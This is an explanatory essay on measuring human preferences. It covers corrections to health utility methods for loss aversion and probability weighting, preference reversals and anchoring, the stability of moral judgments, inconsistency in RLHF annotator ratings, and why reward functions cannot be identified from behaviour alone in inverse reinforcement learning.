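This suggests that the errors in the time trade-off roughly cancel, but only if rating scales have no consistent bias of their own, which Doctor and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out. Van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004), in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time tradeoff utilities*, argue instead that the time trade-off overestimates utilities, based partly on data from 45 healthy people who valued six states of rheumatoid arthritis. If the errors do cancel, correcting only one of them will make the result worse, as Bleichrodt warns about proposals to adjust time trade-offs for discounting alone. That adjustment may be small, since van der Pol and Roux (2005), in *Time preference bias in Time Trade Off*, estimate it at about 0.03 on average.

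### Correcting one answer

Suppose a woman says that back pain for certain is as good as a treatment with an 85% chance of full health and a 15% chance of death. Taken at face value, her utility for back pain is 0.85. Prospect theory gives a different result. Starting from back pain, the treatment offers her a gain of 1 − u or a loss of u. Write w⁺(p) for the weight she gives to a probability p of a gain, and w⁻(p) for the weight she gives to the same probability of a loss. If the two options are equally good to her, then

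w⁺(p) × (1 − u) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u,

which rearranges to

u = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)).

To use this formula we need the weights. Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curve is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ = 1 means no distortion and a lower γ means more. Their 1992 estimates were γ = 0.61 for gains, γ = 0.69 for losses and λ = 2.25. With these values, the 85% chance of full health has a weight of about 0.65 and the 15% chance of death has a weight of about 0.22, so

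u = 0.65 / (0.65 + 2.25 × 0.22) ≈ 0.57.

Correcting for both loss aversion and probability weighting lowers the estimate of her utility from 0.85 to 0.57. Correcting for loss aversion alone gives 0.72, and correcting for probability weighting alone gives 0.75.

These parameters come from gambles for money, and people may not treat years of life the same way. They are also typical values, which may not fit this woman. A better test of the correction would measure each person's loss aversion and probability weighting using questions about health.

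### The experiment with 99 students

In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) had 99 students at a business school in Rotterdam value three health states with both the time trade-off and the standard gamble, in sessions of about 55 minutes. The students imagined that they had lived in perfect health until 50 and then caught a disease that would affect their remaining 20 years. For each state and method, a computer gave them four choices in a row that narrowed down the point at which they were indifferent.

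The states came from the EQ-5D-5L, a standard questionnaire that grades five aspects of health from 1 (no problems) to 5 (extreme problems). The mildest state involved slight problems with walking and usual activities. The middle one involved moderate problems with walking, slight problems with usual activities, and slight pain. The worst involved severe pain, moderate problems with walking and usual activities, and slight problems with self-care.

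The students also answered questions that measured their loss aversion, probability weighting and the value they placed on additional years. Three linked answers are enough to find λ. Suppose a student would only just accept an even chance of gaining five years or losing three. She also says that an even chance of gaining five years or nothing is as good as gaining two years for certain, and that an even chance of losing three years or nothing is as bad as losing one year for certain. For her, gaining two years exactly makes up for losing one, so λ is 2.

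Two students refused to give up any years of life, so the results cover 97. The median λ was 2, and 72% of the students were loss averse. As a group, they overweighted small probabilities and underweighted large ones, though less strongly than Tversky and Kahneman's parameters imply. Lipman and colleagues then corrected each student's utilities using that student's own measurements. The averages were as follows.

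| Health state | Time trade-off | Standard gamble | Gap | Corrected time trade-off | Corrected standard gamble | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.085 | 0.492 | 0.506 | 0.014 |
| Middle | 0.605 | 0.706 | 0.101 | 0.442 | 0.456 | 0.014 |
| Worst | 0.390 | 0.518 | 0.128 | 0.279 | 0.319 | 0.039 |

The gap between the methods was statistically significant for every state before correction and for none afterwards, although almost a third of the gap remained for the worst state.

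The result depended on how closely the correction followed each student's answers. When Lipman and colleagues instead fitted standard curves, including the weighting curve above, to each student's answers, the gaps were 0.102, 0.109 and 0.092, all still significant. Gu, Bhattacharjya and Subramanian (2018), in *Nonparametric estimation of utility functions*, describe the general problem that a formula with a fixed shape can't reproduce a person's answers unless their utility function has that shape. Since fitting standard curves to each student left significant gaps, applying one set of money-based parameters to everybody is unlikely to remove them.

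### Two methods can agree and both be wrong

Agreement between two methods is evidence against errors that affect them differently, but loss aversion affects the time trade-off and the standard gamble in almost the same way. Suppose a man's true utility for back pain is 0.64, he weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains (λ = 2.25), and he doesn't discount later years or distort probabilities. He will accept as few as eight years in full health in place of ten with back pain in the time trade-off, and as low as an 80% chance of full health in the standard gamble. Both methods will therefore give a utility of 0.8 instead of 0.64.

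Lipman and colleagues' data show the same thing. They reported the effect of each correction separately, so we can calculate the gap between the two methods' averages after each one. Correcting both methods for loss aversion alone leaves gaps of 0.093, 0.110 and 0.099, about as large as before for the two milder states. Correcting the time trade-off for discounting and the standard gamble for probability weighting, but not for loss aversion, reduces the gaps for those states to 0.032 and 0.039. For the worst state, neither the loss aversion correction nor the other two corrections reduce the gap much on their own.

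For the milder states, the closing of the gap is therefore mainly evidence for the correction to probabilities. It is little evidence either way on the correction for loss aversion, which has a large effect on the final numbers and, for the mildest state, accounts for the difference between utilities of about 0.6 and about 0.5.

A utility of 0.492 for the mildest state also seems very low, since it implies that a person should give up more than half of their remaining life to be rid of slight problems with walking and usual activities. The official Dutch value for this state is 0.876, though it comes from a different sample and a method that doesn't correct for loss aversion. The students' uncorrected answers were already well below that value, and the correction lowered them further. Lipman and colleagues acknowledge this and call for more research before anyone relies on the corrected values.

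The answers were noisy as well. Of the 97 students, 29 gave at least one state a lower utility than another state that was worse in some respects and better in none. Excluding these students didn't change the main results.

### The follow-up with 150 members of the public

For *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off* (2022), Lipman, Attema and Versteegh interviewed 150 members of the Dutch public for about an hour each. They used only the time trade-off, but covered six health states, some of which many people consider worse than death.

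An ordinary time trade-off can't measure a state that respondents consider worse than death, because they would choose immediate death over ten years in it. The interviewer instead offers a choice between T years in full health and ten years in full health followed by ten in the bad state. If the respondent is indifferent when T is 6, they would give up four healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, and the utility is (6 − 10) / 10 = −0.4.

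Again, most respondents were loss averse, with a median λ of about 2. Discounting varied much more. About 37% of respondents gave more weight to earlier years and 49% gave more weight to later ones, so discounting made almost no difference on average.

The interviewer then showed respondents the utilities that their answers implied and asked whether each was right, too high or too low. These direct judgments give a rough check on the correction. The table shows the average utilities from the original answers, those that respondents confirmed or adjusted, and two corrected versions. The five digits of each state grade mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression.

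| Health state | Original | Confirmed by respondent | Corrected, version A | Corrected, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11211 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 13313 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 35332 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 22434 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.09 | −0.32 |
| 24443 | −0.21 | −0.15 | −0.47 | −1.88 |
| 55555 | −0.68 | −0.72 | −0.94 | −3.41 |

Respondents left between 38% and 69% of the utilities unchanged, depending on the state. Their changes were more often downwards, and usually in the direction that the correction predicted. This gives the correction some support, but respondents' changes were much smaller than the correction's. Lipman and colleagues suggest that the correction may overcorrect. They also point out that respondents may have stayed too close to the number on the screen, and couldn't enter anything below −1.

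The correction has no effect when people refuse to trade, whatever λ is. About 15% of the valuations were exactly 1 because the respondent wouldn't give up any time to avoid the state. One person ended the interview early because trading years of life went against their religion. Loss aversion implies that people give up years reluctantly, so it doesn't describe someone who won't give up any.

### The reference point is a guess

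Versions A and B use the same answers and loss aversion measurements, and differ only in the starting point they assume for questions about states worse than death. Version A assumes that people start from the longer life, including its ten bad years, so loss aversion cancels out of the formula. Version B assumes that they start from ten years in full health, so the formula multiplies the negative utility by λ. A respondent with a λ of 2 who is indifferent at six years has a utility of −0.4 in version A and −0.8 in version B. The average for the worst state in the table is −0.94 in version A and −3.41 in version B.

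The standard gamble has the same problem. The correction to 0.57 assumed that the woman with back pain compared everything with back pain. If she instead compares everything with full health, back pain and death are both losses, λ cancels out, and her utility is 1 − w⁻(0.15), or 0.78. If she compares everything with death, back pain and full health are both gains, and her utility is w⁺(0.85), or 0.65.

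Stiggelbout and Van Osch asked 45 healthy people to think aloud while answering standard gambles, to find out which reference point they used and what they paid attention to. Earlier studies mostly suggest that people use the certain option as their reference point, but Lipman and colleagues cite evidence that some people use full health. If people differ, a single formula will correct some answers in the wrong way.

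Researchers also disagree about the model. Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, found that expected utility worked well when neither option was close to certain, but failed near certainty for about 40% of their subjects. They strongly rejected prospect theory's account of probability weighting and found that a direct preference for certainty explained the results more simply. This matters for the standard gamble because one of its options is always certain. Recent work has not settled on one model. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* (2026) uses a "theory-agnostic" approach that starts from the expected-utility formula and also derives a measure of loss aversion from the gambles.

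### Whether to correct

In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) argue for correcting the utilities inferred from people's answers. Analysts traditionally use expected utility theory both to recommend decisions and to interpret those answers. They keep it for recommendations but interpret the answers with prospect theory, because people don't answer as expected utility theory predicts. Even if expected utility theory is a good guide to how people should choose, interpreting their answers with it can give wrong utilities.

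Bleichrodt and colleagues tested their correction on two kinds of gamble question. In one, the outcomes are fixed and the person gives the probability that makes the options equally good, as in the standard gamble. In the other, the probabilities are fixed and the person gives the certain outcome that would be as good as the gamble. The two kinds of question gave different utilities before the correction but not after it. They propose the correction for cases where an interviewer can't go back to the person and work through the biases with them.

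The first argument against the correction is that it can lead a program to recommend gambles that a patient has said she would refuse. The woman with back pain said she would refuse any treatment with more than a 15% risk of death. With her utility corrected to 0.57, a program that maximises expected utility will recommend a treatment with a 30% risk, because the treatment's expected utility of 0.70 is greater than 0.57.

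Whether that is a mistake depends on whether loss aversion is a bias or part of what she values. Bleichrodt treats it as a bias that recommendations should leave out. Lipman and colleagues, in the study of students, don't call it irrational and say only that it makes the usual formulas inaccurate. If losing her present life would really harm her more than gaining full health would benefit her, correcting for loss aversion leaves out something that matters to her.

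The reversed time trade-off is a good argument for Bleichrodt's view. Loss aversion raises the measured utility of the same back pain when the researcher asks about giving up years and lowers it when the researcher asks about gaining them. Because the effect changes direction with the wording, it is hard to treat as part of how bad the illness is. That justifies distrusting the uncorrected number but not replacing it with 0.57, which depends on an assumed reference point and on parameters estimated from other people's gambles for money.

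The choice between the two numbers often makes no difference. If the treatment has a 10% risk of death, both 0.85 and 0.57 lead to a recommendation to have it. At 30%, they lead to opposite recommendations. An adviser who can still talk to the woman should then show her the conflict and ask her about that treatment directly.

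## Answers given without a settled preference

Correcting an answer for loss aversion or probability weighting makes sense only if the person had a preference before being asked, and sometimes people have none. A constructed preference is one a person forms while answering, from whatever the question makes salient. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but replies anyway, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant.

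A single answer can't show whether the person has a settled preference. Researchers therefore ask the same person about the same thing more than once, or vary a detail that shouldn't matter.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of bets with about the same expected winnings. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first picked which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

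Over six pairs, the students picked the safe bet about half the time. In 83% of those cases, they later put a higher price on the long shot. When they picked the long shot, they later put a higher price on the safe bet only 6% of the time. The students had also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they picked, and these ratings were just as high when they later reversed, so indifference doesn't explain the result.

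No utility function fits both answers. The lowest selling price m is the sum that is exactly as good as playing the bet, so u(m) = EU(bet). Suppose a student asks $4 for the safe bet and $6 for the long shot. If more money is better, u($6) > u($4), and therefore

EU(long shot) > EU(safe bet).

But by choosing the safe bet, the student implied that EU(safe bet) > EU(long shot). The contradiction holds for every u that rises with money. Prospect theory can't resolve it either if its weights and reference point are the same in both tasks.

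Random slips can't explain the pattern either. Suppose a proportion p of the answers came from students who truly preferred the safe bet, and that students slipped at some fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Write a for the proportion of cases in which they both chose the safe bet and priced it higher, b for choosing the safe bet but pricing the long shot higher, c for the opposite reversal, and d for favouring the long shot both times. Then

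p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

The observed proportions were 0.085, 0.425, 0.031 and 0.459, which give a value of about 0.29 for p(1 − p). No value of p fits, because p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. Selling prices averaged $3.56 above the expected winnings for long shots and 7 cents below them for safe bets. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In a second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, the relative size of the prizes affected only people's prices, and the difference in possible losses affected only their choices.

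In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money, after long instructions and several chances to revise their answers. Eleven still reversed at least once. One student, whom Lichtenstein interviewed, preferred to play the safe bet but priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, buy the safe bet back for 400, and repeat the trades, gaining 150 points each time. Of the 11 students, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three changed only after hearing about this scheme. Two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected their true feelings.

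Economists were sceptical of the finding. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, designed experiments to discredit it as far as economics was concerned, but participants still reversed their preferences. Paying them real money seemed to make reversals more common, although later work questions the measure behind that result. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas. Experience may reduce the effect, since in some auction experiments the reversals became smaller in money terms after people had bid repeatedly.

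### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

The most people say they would pay for a product can also depend on a number unrelated to it. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball and two bottles of wine. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for each one. A random draw decided whether they would have to buy something.

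Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. This effect, in which an answer stays close to a number the person has just considered, is called anchoring. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one. Their prices were in a sensible order even though the overall level was arbitrary.

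Someone who checked one student's answers for contradictions would therefore find almost none. Asking more people wouldn't help either if the survey suggested the same starting price to everyone.

### Opinions that do not last

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with about 50% if everyone had answered at random. If some people had fixed opinions and the rest answered at random, 65% would mean that only 30% had fixed opinions, since 0.3 + 0.7 / 2 = 0.65.

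Converse asked people whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, and found that answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. A mixture of fixed opinions and random answers would produce that pattern. If people had instead changed their minds as events unfolded, the answers four years apart should have matched less well.

People with stable opinions can also give different answers over time if the questions are vague. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the instability in survey answers came from error in the questions, and that people's underlying attitudes were far more stable than their answers. John Zaller later proposed that people hold many conflicting considerations on a topic and answer from whichever ones come to mind. On his account, someone whose answer changes may still have views on the topic, but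 there may be no single number for a utility function to represent.

### The same kidney case up to twenty times

Researchers who want an AI system to follow people's moral views usually ask each person only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether asking once is enough. They described pairs of fictional patients and asked participants which one should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 of these questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session repeated the same six cases, with the patients' left and right positions swapped and their features reordered to make the cases harder to recognise.

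In the larger of two studies, with 82 people, each of the six cases appeared twice a session. One was meant to be controversial:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Hours of work a week after the transplant | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | normal | overweight |

About 63% of answers favoured patient A. Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they picked more often. Stability averaged between 86% and 88% for the three controversial cases and at least 99% for the three uncontroversial ones. Across both studies, people departed from their usual answer to controversial cases about 10–18% of the time.

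Stability, as the study defined it, can't fall below 50%, and someone who tossed a coin for all 20 answers would score about 59% on average. So most people's answers were far from random. But someone with a stability of 86% will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Misclicks are an unlikely explanation, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of trials.

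People's answers were less stable on cases that they found difficult or took longer over. The noisy-choice model predicts similar instability when two options are nearly equal. Under that model, picking one patient 86% of the time corresponds to a utility gap of about 1.8. The experiment is therefore better evidence for weak preferences than for absent ones. But statistical models fitted to different sessions made significantly different predictions, so some people may have changed how they weighed the features between days.

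Some changes in people's answers may be improvements. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study, two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count after the interviewer asked for their reasons. Their later answers are arguably closer to their considered values, so treating every change as an error would lose information.

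### Four kinds of answer in AI training data

RLHF relies on judgements that people usually give quickly and only once. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether these judgements express preferences before deciding how to combine them. The paper divides annotators' responses into four types.

| Type | What happens | Example: one person's scores out of 100 for the same reply | Suggested treatment |
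|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator judges by whatever stands out at the time | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads the reply or misunderstands the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words | Fix the task or screen annotators |
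| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, though perhaps not a firm one | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement | Use for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these types in two public data sets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies in their own conversations, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were. To find similar prompts scored by the same person, the researchers used a program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. They called a pair of scores inconsistent if the two differed by 15 points or more. This was true of 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

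They then classified 44 PRISM cases in which a person had given two scores at least 15 points apart to identical replies from the same model to the same prompt. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement artifacts and one a genuine but unsettled preference.

PluriHarms examined how wording affects annotators' harm scores. It included three pairs of prompts, with each pair making essentially the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One pair asked how to manipulate the boron levels in a nuclear reactor while overriding its safety systems. One annotator gave the first version 100 for harm and the second 0.

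Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. When they removed these annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

### Checking the figures

Several of these numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The PRISM figure depends on the similarity of the prompts, but the annotators were scoring replies, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. In the other 71, the annotator may have had good reason to score two different answers to the same question differently.

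The inconsistency rate is also unclear. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues use the same similarity threshold but count 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. The average difference they report for the original 683 pairs, 23.7 points, is also hard to reconcile with a rate of 19.9%. If four fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by almost 60 on average, but the 44 cases they classified differed by only 35.

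The 35.7% inconsistency figure in PluriHarms includes about 106 answers that the paper's appendix classes as consistent. Only three of the seven pairs of prompts were equivalent. In the other four, one prompt was meant to be more harmful, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of cruelty to a cat. For those pairs, the appendix classes a gap of more than 15 points in the expected direction as consistent. Among the three equivalent pairs, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points.

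The 44 classified cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for disagreement, which excluded people who scored the same greeting consistently. The coders also used the type of content to classify cases, which helps explain why they classified every inconsistent score for a greeting or other generic exchange as a non-attitude. Some of these inconsistencies may instead have arisen because people in PRISM scored several models' replies side by side. A greeting might have earned a low score next to a warmer one and a high score next to a failed reply.

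The link between inconsistency and leniency may come partly from the way they measured inconsistency. For each annotator and each theme, such as harm to children, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the person's scores within the theme / variance expected from random sets of that person's scores.

Suppose one annotator gives all five prompts on a theme a score of 100. Their inconsistency is 0. Another gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 because the prompts differ in severity. If that person's scores vary about as much across all themes, their inconsistency is about 1, even if they would give the same five scores tomorrow. Ghafouri and colleagues associate that value with weak or absent preferences. People who rate nearly everything on a serious theme close to the top of the scale will look consistent and also have high average scores.

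The published 18.6% also needs care because it is close to the sum of two separate counts. In the appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took the majority verdict. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. Removing the less consistent half therefore changed about 11% of verdicts, while adding the two counts gives 28 out of 150, or about 18.7%.

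None of this tests whether filtering improves a chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that training on the filtered data produces a better reward model.

The scores for equivalent prompts are more convincing evidence that wording matters. One pair was about how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app. About 22% of annotators gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were nearly the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor prompts, about 24% of annotators had gaps that large, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Averaging over more annotators would have cancelled out the differences in the first pair but not the second. With only three equivalent pairs, we can't tell which case is more typical.

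### Could a better noise model handle it?

Many engineers would reply that they already have tools for inconsistent answers. The noisy-choice model allows for mistakes, and extended versions can give each annotator a different reliability or add effects for particular items. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, and that if someone picks reply A over reply B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on that as a weak preference. But they object that a non-attitude, a constructed preference and a misread question call for different treatment, and that extra parameters don't by themselves show which one is present.

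Suppose 30 out of 100 annotators prefer reply A to reply B and always pick it, while the other 70 have no view. If those 70 answer at random, A will get about 65 votes. The noisy-choice model will then correctly rank A above B, but it will infer a utility gap of about 0.6, which understates how strongly the first group prefers A. If the 70 instead always pick the reply shown first, and that reply is B, then B will win by 70 votes to 30 and the model will learn the wrong order.

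A richer model could correct this by estimating the effect of position, but only from data in which the order varies. Similarly, it can't separate the effect of a phrase from that of the underlying request unless people have also judged the same request worded differently. The engineers' reply is therefore right about biases whose source somebody has identified and varied in the data, but that data still has to be collected.

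Even then, some cases will remain indistinguishable. Someone who has carefully judged two replies to be equally good and someone who doesn't care will both pick each reply half the time. Treating both people as indifferent may do little harm for that pair of replies, but it would be wrong to conclude that the second person has considered the matter.

### Repeating, rewording and reordering

Developers can look for unsettled preferences with a few simple checks.

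| Test | What a changed answer suggests | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same question later | No preference, a near-tie, carelessness or a change of mind | A bias that affects the answer every time |
| Reword the question without changing its meaning | A preference constructed from the wording | A misunderstanding that both wordings share |
| Reorder the options | Picking by position, or not reading closely | Effects of anything other than order |
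| Ask for a price or rating as well as a choice | A preference that depends on the form of the answer | A bias common to both forms |

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't answer from memory. For a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds only $250 to the $5,000 cost. One repeated item isn't enough to tell whether an annotator is choosing at random, because someone who picks between two replies at random will match their earlier answer half the time. With 20 repeated items, that person has less than a 1% chance of matching 16 or more.

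The timing of the repeats affects what we can infer from a changed answer. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), another study of kidney allocation, repeats cases both within a session and across sessions. A person who gives two different answers within the same session probably hasn't changed their moral views. If their answers are consistent within each session but differ from one week to the next, a change of view is more plausible.

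Passing the repeat test doesn't prove that a preference is settled. The student who priced the long shot at 550 points had chosen the safe bet all three times he was asked. His three prices for the long shot were 500, 650 and 550, and he always priced the safe bet at 400. Repeating either question alone would have made him look reliable, and only comparing his choices with his prices would have revealed the reversal.

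Rewording a question requires care because a small addition can change its meaning. A person with settled views could answer yes to "Is this response accurate?" and no to "Is this response accurate and complete?" Asking the same person both versions gives clearer results than asking different people, who may disagree for other reasons, but that person is more likely to notice the similarity and repeat their first answer.

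None of these tests will catch people who consistently interpret a question differently than the researcher intended. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, their scores will measure different things, even if each annotator gives the same answers every time. Researchers can detect this by interviewing annotators about how they understood the question, or by asking about accuracy, completeness and tone separately.

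Developers can also offer an "unsure" option. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this and note that survey answers shift dramatically when researchers add one. Some people who choose it will have no view, while others will have a view but find the case difficult. The option at least gives people with no view an alternative to making up a number.

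## Why choices alone do not separate values from mistakes

People make mistakes when they choose as well as when they answer questions, and a record of their choices doesn't show which ones were mistakes. This limits what we can learn by watching what people do, which is an obvious remedy if their answers change with the wording and form of a question. Someone who buys cake every day has paid for it and eaten it, which seems better evidence of what they value than a rating, but those purchases may still be mistakes.

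### Treating inconsistency as random error

Some methods for learning utilities from behaviour assume that people choose consistently, but people often don't. Nielsen and Jensen's *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior* (2004) introduced the first algorithms to handle inconsistent behaviour, according to *Utility Extraction*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. These algorithms treat inconsistent choices as random deviations from an underlying "true" utility function, as the noisy-choice model does.

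If the deviations are random, more data solves the problem. *Recovering utility* (2023) derives how many choices an analyst needs to estimate a utility function to a given accuracy when people's choices contain random errors.

As with answers to questions, more data doesn't help if the errors all go the same way. Suppose a man would rather eat fruit, but his cafeteria puts the cake next to the till and he takes it on 80% of days. The noisy-choice model gives cake a utility advantage over fruit of ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4. More receipts would make that estimate more precise, but it would still have the wrong sign, because he prefers fruit.

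By about 2012, writers on AI alignment were discussing Nielsen and Jensen's proposal, and some wanted an account of errors based on neuroscience. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm pointed to research that divides human valuation into model-free processes, which rely on habit and past reward, and model-based processes, which take more effort because they work out the consequences of each option. They suggested treating inconsistent choices as cases in which habit had overridden deliberation. In the cafeteria, that would mean discounting the man's choice when he grabs cake at the till and trusting his choice of fruit when he plans his meals.

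This gives the right answer for him only because we assumed that his deliberate choices express his values. Another man might help strangers without thinking, but find reasons not to whenever he stops to think. He might well consider the habit a better guide to his values. Neuroscience could help us identify which process produced a choice, but we would still have to decide which process to trust.

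### What goes into inverse reinforcement learning, and what comes out

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with a description of an environment: the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. It also needs the person's policy (a rule giving their action in every state), or at least a sample of their actions. The analyst usually supplies a discount factor for later rewards. IRL then produces a reward function under which the observed behaviour is the best available.

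Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. There are always many, including one that gives every action a reward of zero, which makes all policies equally good.

An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method therefore needs an extra rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour. Ng and Russell's rule was to pick one under which that behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. Later researchers objected that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, so they may not clearly beat the alternatives. In any case, the rule selects a convenient reward function without further evidence about the person. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL methods with those that economists use to infer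 preferences from sequences of choices.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, like the arbitrary scale of a utility function. But reward functions that fit the same behaviour can also differ in ways that would change how a system acts.

### Coffee or the left-hand button

Suppose a drinks machine dispenses coffee from the left button and tea from the right, and a woman presses the left button every morning. A reward that comes one step later counts for 0.9 times as much as an immediate one. In both of the following explanations of her behaviour, tea and pressing the right button have a reward of zero.

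| | Reward for pressing left | Reward for having coffee | Total value of pressing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes coffee | 0 | 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| She likes pressing the left button | 9 | 0 | 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 |

As long as the machine stays the same, watching her cannot separate the two. If the supplier swaps the drinks and she likes coffee, she will press the right-hand button, but a robot that had learned the second reward function would keep pressing the left-hand one and bring her tea.

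This is an example of reward shaping. Write r(s, a) for the reward for taking action a in state s, δ for the discount factor, and p(s′ | s, a) for the probability that the action leads to state s′. Choose any function h that gives each state a number. Then

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · h(s′) − h(s), summed over all next states s′,

leads to exactly the same behaviour as r. The formula adds the discounted value of h when the person is about to enter a state and subtracts it again once they are there, so nothing they do can gain from it. In the example, h is 10 for having coffee and 0 everywhere else. The cancellation depends on the probabilities p, which is why it fails when the machine changes.

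Rawat and Rust describe an experiment with a simulated four-legged ant. One training method learned a reward that mixed up the ant's goal with its body's mechanics, and the ant failed completely when researchers disabled two of its legs. A method designed to separate the goal from the body's mechanics produced a reward from which the ant learned to crawl.

The ambiguity matters less when the environment stays much the same. Google researchers used IRL to infer route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and Rawat and Rust report that this improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. A recommender like this can do well without identifying why drivers prefer a route, because it chooses among familiar roads.

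### Assumptions that narrow down the reward

A utility or reward function is identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out, perhaps apart from harmless differences such as scale. Behaviour alone isn't enough. With ten states and three possible actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find, but behaviour provides only 20 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the three actions in each state must add up to 1.

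Economists often supply the missing ten numbers by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state. In a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, for example, the researchers set the value of giving up on the story to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model can fit the observed choices perfectly and still get the rewards wrong.

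Even with this assumption, an analyst has to know the discount factor and what people believe their actions will lead to. Analysts often assume that these beliefs are correct. If the woman at the drinks machine presses the left button because she wrongly thinks it dispenses hot chocolate, we will then conclude that she likes coffee.

Another way to narrow down the reward is to observe the same person in a different environment, for example after the supplier has swapped the drinks. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that two environments are enough to identify rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) argues that choices made under uncertainty can also be more informative. The paper assumes that people maximise expected utility, but acknowledges that they may not.

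Partial knowledge of the rewards can also be enough for some predictions about new situations. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that these predictions are the same for every reward function that fits the data.

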